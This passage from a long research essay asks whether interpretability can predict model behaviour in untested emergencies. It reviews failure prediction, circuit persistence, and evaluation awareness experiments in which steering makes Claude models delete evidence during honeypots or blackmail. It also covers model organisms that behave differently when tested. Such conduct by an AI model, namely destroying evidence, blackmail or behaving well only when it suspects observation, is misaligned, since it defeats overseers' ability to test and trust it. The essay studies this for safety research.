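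| Exam options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on | 0.765 | 0.784 |
| Distracting extra option in the exam question | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| Harry Potter question reworded | 0.772 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. With Chinese names, it put about 3 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 233 for the best alternative, which was confidence in the first tokens of the answer at temperature 1 (without rescaling the probabilities).

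In most settings the lead is much smaller, and it exceeds 0.1 only for liras and Chinese names. But this comparison puts counterfactual simulation at a disadvantage, because the best alternative in each setting was picked after the results were known, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to pick. For example, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.840 when the price question contained typing errors, but 0.444, worse than guessing, when the gift question was reworded. Averaged over all ten settings, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86, and the best single alternative scored 0.72.

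Counterfactual simulation did better mainly when the kind of input changed. On familiar inputs, a probe beat it on prices and Harry Potter, and confidence beat it on exam questions. In a further experiment with cities, each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. Examples from Vietnam hardly affected Llama's accuracy, while examples from Suriname lowered it more than those from any other country tested. When the examples changed from Vietnam to Suriname, the score for confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.69, but the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

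These results also provide some protection against the illusions that patching can produce, because a direction that affects the output only when patched should be a poor guide to the mistakes a model makes by itself. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that passed the interchange test but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two candidate locations pass the interchange test equally well, they recommend choosing the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

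### What a correctness score leaves out

The task stayed the same in every setting, and only the names, wording or format changed. In an emergency, the task itself may change, and then there may be no familiar algorithm to check for.

The method also requires researchers to know the algorithm beforehand. For the exam questions, they knew how Llama selects an option but not how it solves law or algebra problems, and counterfactual simulation had little or no advantage. The Harry Potter task most resembles a safety rule, since the model has to withhold information it has learned. The researchers had identified only a variable for whether to refuse, and with longer passages the method was a considerably worse predictor than the model's confidence in its answer.

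A low score means that the usual algorithm is probably not producing the answer, but it does not show what is. This hardly matters for a question about a gift, because there are few ways to be wrong. It would matter more if the algorithm kept a system within its instructions, because people would want to know what the system would do without it.

Even with a high AUC-ROC, most alarms can be false if wrong answers are rare. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in Huang and colleagues' test, nine alarms in ten would be correct. If only one answer in 1,000 were wrong, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

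Counterfactual simulation has to run the model on the new input to obtain its activations, which is its most serious limit as a source of validated laws. Operators can use it to spot a problem with an input they already have, perhaps before the system acts on its answer, but it doesn't let developers predict what the model will do in a crisis for which nobody has the input.

### Circuits that change with the input

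A developer who doesn't have the exact input might still look for signs that a model lacks a general method. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compared the circuits that Gemma-2 2B uses for different kinds of addition. Sun divided sums into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each kind, Sun ranked more than 79,000 connections by how much ablating them would affect the model's performance, and then measured how closely the rankings agreed.

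The 64 kinds of sum fell into roughly five families with similar circuits. Sums with the longer number first and sums with the longer number second mostly belonged to different families, although the order doesn't change the correct answer. When Gemma added a two-digit number and a six-digit number, it was right 70 per cent of the time if the six-digit number came first and 47 per cent of the time if the two-digit number came first.

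This fits the idea that Gemma has several partial methods for adding instead of one procedure. But Sun extracted each circuit from the same kind of sum that the model was then tested on, so the circuits explain the failures after the fact rather than predicting them. A prediction would use circuits from short sums to estimate accuracy on longer ones.

A change of circuit can also be hard to interpret. Sun tested another small model, phi-1.5, on evaluating logical expressions. Brackets don't change the value of an expression built only from "not" and a truth value, yet the model used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40 per cent when Sun added them. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the value, so Sun took a change of circuit there as evidence that the model followed the order of operations. Telling the good change from the bad one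 required already knowing how the task should work. Different circuits may also carry out the same algorithm, but Sun's measure still counts them as different.

### Making a model miscount

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) went further in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* and predicted a particular failure from a mechanism. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed width, such as an old email. The model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, but it receives text as tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain.

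According to their explanation, attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left. Later layers compare that space with the length of the next word. In one prompt with lines of up to 50 characters, the current line had reached 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would have brought it to 51, and Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

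The model represents the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional part of activation space. In an intervention test like those on earlier circuits, the researchers could change whether Haiku broke the line by replacing this position with the one for a different count.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. At a line break, these heads normally attend to the previous line break. In records of changes to computer code, some of them instead attended to the characters "@@", which mark a point where a line's count might reasonably restart. The researchers reasoned that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly.

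The researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters to see whether any odd characters would have the same effect. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the model's first choice. The few pairs that badly disrupted the prediction came mostly from code. The disruption also tended to be greater when a pair drew more of the counting heads' attention. The illusion also worked when the researchers directly asked Haiku to compare the lengths of two lines.

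A person testing line breaks would have had little reason to put "@@" in a sentence about metals, so ordinary testing could easily have missed this error. Researchers found it by studying the mechanism, and their prediction was specific enough that the experiment could have disproved it. Haiku is also a commercial model, so it is closer than GPT-2 small to the systems people worry about, although much stronger models have since replaced it.

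Still, the prediction gave only the direction of the effect, and the comparison of 180 pairs used a single prompt. The account of how Haiku counts in ordinary text did not include "@@". The researchers found it by looking at the same heads in code, where they have another use. Finding such errors in advance therefore depends on surveying what a mechanism's components do in other kinds of text, and a survey can miss the kind that matters. Gurnee and colleagues also left unresolved how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

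### Models that agree until the inputs change

Several rules may fit everything a model does on familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues created this situation deliberately in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, a string was either properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `(()`. A model could therefore learn to classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets of each kind.

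Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as )((). A model that counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks the nesting rejects them. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every string. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, including three that rejected them all. The other 176 fell between these two groups. Models that differed only in random starting weights or the order of training examples could differ by more than 90 percentage points on the new strings.

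Eighteen models followed a third rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have been only about 75 per cent accurate. Half of those strings were properly nested, and the rule would get all of them right but about half of the others wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that something else overrode it on familiar strings. The rule survived only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a procedure that steadily shrinks the weights.

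To predict which models would check the nesting, Li and colleagues looked at attention on familiar strings. In the string `())(()`, for example, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one gives a running total of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The total falls below zero at the third bracket, which closes a bracket that was never opened. Some attention heads separated such violations from the other positions by giving them either more attention or less. If a head did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position, they took it as a sign that the model checks nesting.

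Among the two- and three-layer models, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. One-layer models never had one, which correctly indicated that they would not check nesting but could not show which of them would count and which would go by the first bracket.

The researchers also tested predictions on held-out models. Predictions based on the presence of a head had an AUC-ROC of 0.85, and those based on a few general statistics about attention had 0.88. Predictions based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay did better, at 0.95. Looking inside the models helped when the held-out models used a combination of depth and weight decay that was not in the predictor's training data. In that test, the training settings scored 0.54,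 close to chance, while the presence of the head scored 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75.

### Components that matter only on new inputs

Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. The effects on new strings were often large and only weakly related to the effects on familiar ones, with a correlation of 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

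Some heads whose presence predicted that a model would check nesting were suppressing that rule. In models with heads that attended to violations in the new strings, removing those heads' attention patterns made the models check nesting less. Models with heads that attended to the positions without violations were also more likely to check nesting, but removing those heads' patterns made the models reject even more of the improper strings.

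To find this difference, the researchers had to sort the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, removing either type tended to make models check nesting less. A quarter of the heads of one type changed what they attended to when the strings changed. Someone with only the familiar strings would therefore have known that the heads were informative but could not have told which supported the rule and which suppressed it.

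This is a problem for anyone who verifies a mechanism only where tests are possible. Suppose a researcher ablates a head on familiar inputs, sees almost no effect and leaves it out of the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness stays near 1, and the remainder, which now includes that head, appears negligible. But on a new input, the same head may largely decide the answer. The neglected rule about the first bracket poses the same danger, because it has no detectable effect on familiar strings. A bound on the remainder therefore applies only to the inputs on which somebody measured it.

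Li and colleagues suggest that spare components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, may compensate for a missing head on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

The finding may not be typical. Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". All the training sentences fitted both rules. The presence of a head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted whether a model would follow the correct rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Ablating such heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so they neither supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppressing heads as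 proof that such cases exist, and do not claim that they are common.

### Causes and correlates

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to solve a task can reliably indicate how it will behave. One of their comparisons supports this directly, because it moves a probe without changing its type. With Chinese names, a probe on the activations that hold the position scored 0.806, while one on the last token of the prompt scored 0.607. The second probe relied on something that tracked correctness on familiar inputs but largely stopped tracking it when the names changed.

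Li and colleagues argue that a reliable sign is enough for prediction, whether or not it is a cause. They compare their work to genetics, where researchers have found a link between red hair and sensitivity to pain without supposing that the hair causes it. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe reality.

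Huang and colleagues predict which inputs a single model will get wrong, while Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule. A sign can work well for the second task if the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the sign. But to learn that the sign works, Li and colleagues needed a population of models already tested on the new strings, and developers have no such population for the critical regime.

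A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and sailors had good reason to rely on barometers. But a barometer can't predict storms from inside an aircraft's pressurised cabin. Someone who knows that barometers respond to air pressure could work this out before take-off, but not from a long record of successful forecasts alone. Likewise, the adjustable parameters in the old weapons codes gave no way to tell in advance when the codes' predictions would fail.

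A correlate could still qualify as a validated law within the range where researchers have tested it. Causal knowledge is most useful for extending that range, but the bracket models show that a causal test on familiar inputs isn't enough to extend it. Researchers also need a reason, independent of the tests already done, to expect the same cause to operate on the new input.

A model's weights sometimes give grounds for predicting how it will respond to untested inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of Haiku's attention heads aligns each character count with a slightly larger line width. They could see this alignment in the head's weights for counts up to about 150, so they had grounds to expect the head to detect the end of a line at any width in that range, including untested widths. But that head's weights did not show that "@@" would disturb the count, because the disturbance began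 in other heads.

A good correlate may be enough for an alarm that runs alongside a model in ordinary use, because its operators will see some of its mistakes and can learn where it fails. Developers who rely on a correlate in the critical regime can't learn this way, so they need a reason in advance to think that its correlation with the model's behaviour will still hold there.

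## Changing internal states to imitate situations that cannot be staged

Developers can write an input that looks like an emergency. They can stage a temptation, which researchers call a honeypot, by giving a model a company's invented emails, tools that appear to delete real files and a motive for deleting them. But a capable model may recognise that the situation is staged. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on a model released in 2025, describes 100 honeypots in which the model did nothing harmful, but more than 80 per cent of the time it wrote that the scenario might be a test.

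Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. A safety test can mislead if the network's activations differ between the two situations and its behaviour depends on that difference, whether or not this resembles human awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

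A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

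### Steering away from "this is a test"

One response is to change the model's internal state instead of the scenario. Researchers look for a direction in activation space that represents "this is a test", shift the activations the opposite way while the model works through a honeypot, and see what it does.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in a pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at some layer for the last token of prompt $x$, the direction is the average difference

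$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

and steering replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $m$ is the typical length of a list of activations at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is a tenth as long as a typical list and points towards real use.

A steered honeypot tests the real model without real stakes, much as a subcritical experiment uses real plutonium without a chain reaction. But steering changes the model being tested, whereas nobody alters the plutonium to make it imitate an explosion. Researchers therefore also need to know what else the steering changed.

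### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the suspicion

Anthropic took some of its directions from contrasting sentences and others from a sparse autoencoder, including a feature it labelled "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing any of them made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. On the 100 honeypots, the rate of harmful actions rose from zero to at most 8 or 9 per cent. With most directions it stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 per cent. The previous model, Sonnet 4, acted harmfully about 11 per cent of the time without steering.

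In one honeypot, the model learned that a compliance scan would expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally it refused. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model may originally have refused partly because it suspected a test, though it had not mentioned one. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which Anthropic notes is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, so the steering may instead have made it reason less well.

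The effect varied between tests. Harmful actions rose from zero to one or a few on 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, but stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and some steering directions raised its rate of harmful actions on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

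Results for later models are broadly similar. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

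Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but they have tried the method on models with public weights. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports significant effects on safety that varied by model. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise self-preservation scores in either of the two models steered.

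Such a null result is reassuring only if the steering removed the suspicion. Otherwise, the model would behave well for the same reason as before.

### A belief, or something that goes with it

Heidari and colleagues' direction separated real users' conversations from an honesty test in all six models they studied, with an AUC-ROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, the conversations and test questions also differ in style and subject, so a direction that tracked exam-like wording might separate them just as well.

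They then checked whether the direction predicted which individual prompts would lead a model to write about being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. These results are weaker evidence against the direction than they seem, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness, which leaves little variation for any measure to correlate with. A model can also recognise a test without writing about it.

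To try to get round the second problem, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the symbol. The symbol labels each prompt, so researchers can use it to check methods that read activations.

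The direction from the same 16 pairs predicted the symbol no better than guessing. Its median AUC-ROC over four sets of prompts was 0.485, measured just before the model began to reason. The best of ten such directions and classifiers reached 0.661. The direction from the 16 pairs could still change how often the symbol appeared. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards real use | Told that it is not a test |
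|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| Questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |

Steering nearly eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon. On the prompts that most resembled an exam, it left most of the symbols in place, so steering strong enough to change behaviour can leave most of a model's apparent recognition of a test intact. Telling the model that it was not being tested removed almost all of the symbols on those prompts, but this may not work on a model that has learned to distrust such assurances.

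The symbol is also an imperfect label. It followed the cues of a test question, but was slightly less common when the untrained model remarked that a request seemed designed to test it. A honeypot depends on whether the model recognises that sort of trap, so the failure to predict the symbol may be weak evidence about directions that track suspicion of a trap.

Anthropic looked for evidence that its features affect behaviour without steering. It ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted which were harmful slightly better than chance. The features may therefore play some part in normal behaviour, but Anthropic stresses that they explain little of the variation.

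### Pushes that have nothing to do with tests

Anthropic tested whether any sufficiently strong steering would make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, in which case the experiment would show nothing about evaluation awareness. Steering along ten random dictionary features produced no harmful actions on the honeypots, which is good evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The random features had the same size as the test-related dictionary features, but Anthropic did not match them to the size of the directions it had made from contrasting sentences.

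Control directions derived from sentences about shelving a book may provide a harder comparison. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article, describes an AISI team's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. The team derived one control direction from a pair of sentences, one about placing a book on the top shelf and the other about placing it on the bottom shelf. According to the article, this direction changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the one for evaluation awareness. Pushing towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while pushing towards "top shelf" led the model to write that it was in a test and to refrain from blackmail.

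If the article is accurate, the shelf direction may have affected both suspicion and conduct, so the result doesn't prove that they are unconnected. But it does mean a direction's label is poor evidence of what the direction changes. The team reportedly still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a related ambiguity in GPT-OSS-20b, where sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as scheming features did.

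A direction can also combine two concepts. Suppose $e$ represents suspicion of a test, $r$ represents refusal, and both are directions of length 1, perpendicular to each other. Researchers looking for suspicion find the direction $v = 0.8e + 0.6r$. Subtracting $5v$ removes 4 units of suspicion, as they intended, but also 3 units of refusal. The model would then refuse less often even if suspicion had no influence on its refusals.

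Anthropic considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because its contrasting sentences did not mention good or bad behaviour. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes neurons that combine evaluation awareness with refusal. One intervention partly restored the refusal rate while still suppressing talk of tests, so at least some of the lost refusals did not depend on whether the model talked about a test.

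### States the model may never enter

Strong steering can break a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses when steered at some layers and strengths. Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand to get visible effects without serious damage, and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts. These steps remove obvious failures, but they would miss a model that still writes fluently while weighing consequences less carefully.

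Steering a model during a honeypot test may also put it in a state that no real emergency would produce. The prompt still contains every clue that it is staged, while the steering counteracts the model's usual response to those clues. A real emergency would involve neither the clues nor the steering. As with a misleading activation patch, the resulting behaviour may occur only in the altered network. Researchers could check this by comparing the steered activations with those from realistic inputs that the same model treats as genuine, although they would have to choose safe inputs.

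Models might also learn to notice steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tuned models detected that someone had added a concept to their activations, and identified the concept. If a model could do this without such training, it might infer from the steering that it was being tested.

### More than the absence of a test

A model that no longer suspects a test might conclude that it is in an ordinary conversation, or in a real company with people watching, rather than that it could do harm without anyone stopping it. One of Anthropic's contrasts replaced an AI under test with an AI talking to a user, although the honeypots contained automated instructions and no user. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, telling the model that it was in deployment reduced the symbol's frequency on exam questions only from 99.7 to 98.3 per cent. A developer can test a deployed system, so a model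 could believe the statement and still suspect a test.

To imitate the critical regime, researchers would need to change several of the model's beliefs together, including whether anyone is monitoring it and whether its actions have real effects. The Mythos Preview experiments reportedly included a separate direction for sensitivity to monitoring, and steering with it produced the highest misalignment score of the six conditions. The choice of which beliefs to change therefore matters to the result.

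Suppression could also remove something the model would use in real life. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may reason about whether it is being tested as part of recognising misuse, and that it would also do this in realistic conditions. If so, the steered model would cooperate with criminals more readily than the deployed model. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's "fake or suspicious content" feature could cause the same problem, since a suspicious email can be a reason for caution whether or not it is part of a test.

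The more realistic a test scenario is, the less steering has to imitate. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulations of a leading AI laboratory to look for sabotage by four models and to study whether the models could tell tests from deployment. But Anthropic acknowledges that understanding a model perfectly in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world.

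### Models whose hidden behaviour is known

The best reply to these doubts is to test steering on a model when researchers already know how it behaves outside tests. Donnelly and colleagues describe how Hua and colleagues trained such a model. It added type hints, which are optional labels in code, during evaluations but not in deployment, and it treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment made it add fewer type hints. Because the researchers had trained the deployment behaviour themselves, they could tell that the model had moved towards it and had not merely changed.

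This shows that steering can reveal behaviour that a model otherwise shows only in real use. It also lets researchers measure error by comparing the rate of a behaviour under steering with its rate when the model has no reason to suspect a test. They could then repeat the comparison with the shelf direction, which should not reliably reproduce the hidden behaviour.

It is less clear how far this success extends to normally trained models. Hua and colleagues' training deliberately linked recognition of a test to one harmless habit. In an ordinary model, the link may be weaker or may run through many features. As Anthropic suggests, evaluation awareness might increase the influence of ethical principles on the model's behaviour, without any hidden plan to behave differently. A direction that switches off a trained habit may not remove this influence, and nobody has an independent record of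 what the model would do without it.

Donnelly and colleagues' model is closer to an ordinary one, because it recognises tests from cues in the prompt and does not depend on a fictional company. But it rarely used its symbol on tasks that involved tools, even when told that it was being tested (6.3 per cent on one set and 0.4 per cent on another). It therefore provides hardly any labels for situations in which an AI system could delete files or disable its monitoring. To estimate the method's error in those situations, researchers would need models with known hidden behaviour in such tasks, trained in enough different ways to show whether the error depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

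## Whether mechanisms persist in larger and retrained models

Suppose researchers understood one model well enough to predict what it would do in an emergency. Its developer would eventually replace it, and the explanation would apply to the new model only if the two shared relevant mechanisms.

When a model is retrained or made larger, its behaviour persists if the new model gives the same outputs, its algorithm persists if the new model reaches those outputs by the same steps, and its components persist if the same parts, such as attention head 6 in layer 4, carry out those steps. A law needs only the algorithm to persist. If the components persisted too, researchers would know where to look for the algorithm, but models of different designs may not even have the same number of heads.

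### Early evidence of continuity

By 2023, researchers had found circuits mainly in small models, and it was unclear whether their methods would work on much larger ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, by studying how it answers multiple-choice exam questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feedforward layers. Just 32 of the heads and 13 of the feedforward layers accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question's run into a second question's run, Chinchilla mostly gave the first question's answer.

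Lieberum and colleagues looked most closely at "correct letter" heads. Other heads first gather information about the right answer and signal its position in the list, such as third. A correct letter head compares this signal with each label, attends to the matching one and copies its letter to the output. The researchers could compress the lists of numbers that these heads compare to three dimensions without reducing performance. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. The heads therefore seem to use both a general representation of "nth item in a list" and something specific to the usual letters.

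Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla is evidence that interpretability methods work on a large model. Shao and colleagues cite it as evidence that mechanisms persist from one model to another, but it supports that claim less well. The smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do the task, so Lieberum and colleagues had no small-model circuit to compare with Chinchilla's.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 copies of each during its training on 300 billion tokens. One of the tasks was the choice between Mary and John. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task as well as before. An explanation that named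 this head would have become wrong partway through training.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads thought to carry out each step, then divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have influenced the same point in the network. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the heads that directly favour the right name accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect, and the heads for earlier steps generally accounted for more than half. These shares stayed fairly stable while individual heads changed roles, so the algorithm for this task persisted even though its components changed.

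The match between models was not exact. The 160-million-weight model had no heads devoted to detecting repeated names, although the larger ones did. Pythia also differed from GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues first found the circuit. Both have heads that lower the probability of words already in the text. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the probability of the right name, while in Pythia they lower that of the wrong name and so improve performance. Someone who used GPT-2 small to predict what these heads do in Pythia would be right about their effect on repeated words but wrong about whether they help the model answer correctly.

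Every Pythia model was also trained on the same text, which could explain much of the similarity. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that results would differ on harder tasks, which a model can solve in more ways.

Developers also fine-tune existing models, or train them further on new data. Prakash and colleagues studied this in 2024 in models with 7 billion weights, using a task that required tracking entities in a text. In Shao and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms rather than replacing them with entirely new ones. Researchers' findings about a model may therefore still hold after it is fine-tuned. This is weaker evidence that mechanisms persist in separately trained models, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the mechanism. Training a model against an internal signal can also change what that signal indicates.

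### Mapping a circuit into a larger model

Shao and colleagues asked in 2026 whether a circuit in a small model could reveal which components matter in a larger one. They gave each component of the small model a score for its importance to a task, and wrote the scores as a list $s_S$. A grid of numbers $W$ converts this list into predicted scores for the larger model:

$$\hat s_L = s_S W$$

For Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, this turns 528 scores into 700. To train $W$, the researchers ran the larger model on altered prompts and restored each component's normal activation to a degree set by its predicted score. Training adjusted $W$ to bring the output close to normal while restoring as little as possible. They trained $W$ on five tasks and tested it on a sixth.

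They then kept the highest-scoring components of the larger model and measured the faithfulness $f$ of the resulting circuit. Keeping more components usually raises $f$, so they repeated this for circuits of different sizes and took the area under the curve:

$$\text{recovery score} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk$$

where $k$ is the proportion of components kept. A random $W$ scored 0.25, not zero. The likely reason is that the curve has to end at $f=1$, when the circuit is the whole network. If $f$ is zero for every circuit up to half the network, and a straight line joins that point to the end, the area is a triangle of $0.5 \times 1/2 = 0.25$. A score of 0.25 therefore probably means that the ranking found nothing useful.

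The table compares average scores for a random $W$, the trained $W$ on tasks excluded from its training, and direct attribution, which scores the larger model's components by analysing that model itself.

| Small and larger model | Random | Trained mapping | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
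| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the mapping did better than analysing the larger model directly, but only because of the two arithmetic tasks. Direct attribution found almost nothing on these, scoring 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, while the mapping scored 0.51 and 0.49. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.44 and the mapping 0.41. Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner results on small models, which the mapping then carries over to larger ones. But within the Llama family, direct attribution did much better on the 8-billion-weight model than on the 3-billion-weight one, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

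For the 8-billion-weight Llama, the mapping recovered between half and two-thirds as much as direct attribution, and for Qwen it was barely better than random. The mapping to the 8-billion-weight model worked better from a model with 1 billion weights than from one with 3 billion, so the loss didn't simply grow with the difference in size. The mapping also failed on the famous Mary-and-John task. When Shao and colleagues applied it from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium without training it on that task, it scored 0.25, against 1.42 for direct attribution.

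Still, something did carry over between the smaller Llamas, because shuffling the small model's scores or the columns of the trained $W$ reduced recovery on every task. Matching components at a similar depth in the two models scored 0.25 throughout. A more flexible mapping did better on the tasks it was trained on and closely related ones, but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks.

The method can save work in studying many tasks in the same pair of models. It can't predict the circuits of a model that doesn't exist yet, because training $W$ requires running the larger model. "Unseen" refers only to the task. The scores show which components matter but not what algorithm they carry out.

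### When two circuits look different

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about concluding that two models use different mechanisms because their circuits differ. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so after A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, the answer is D. The researchers tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each combination of model and word set, 75 in total.

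In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three extractions for the same band. Yet a circuit from one extraction was about as accurate on another extraction's test data as on its own. The model seems to have many interchangeable routes for the same computation, and which ones the search finds seems to depend partly on chance. If that happens within one model, a mismatch between two models' circuits is poor evidence that their algorithms differ.

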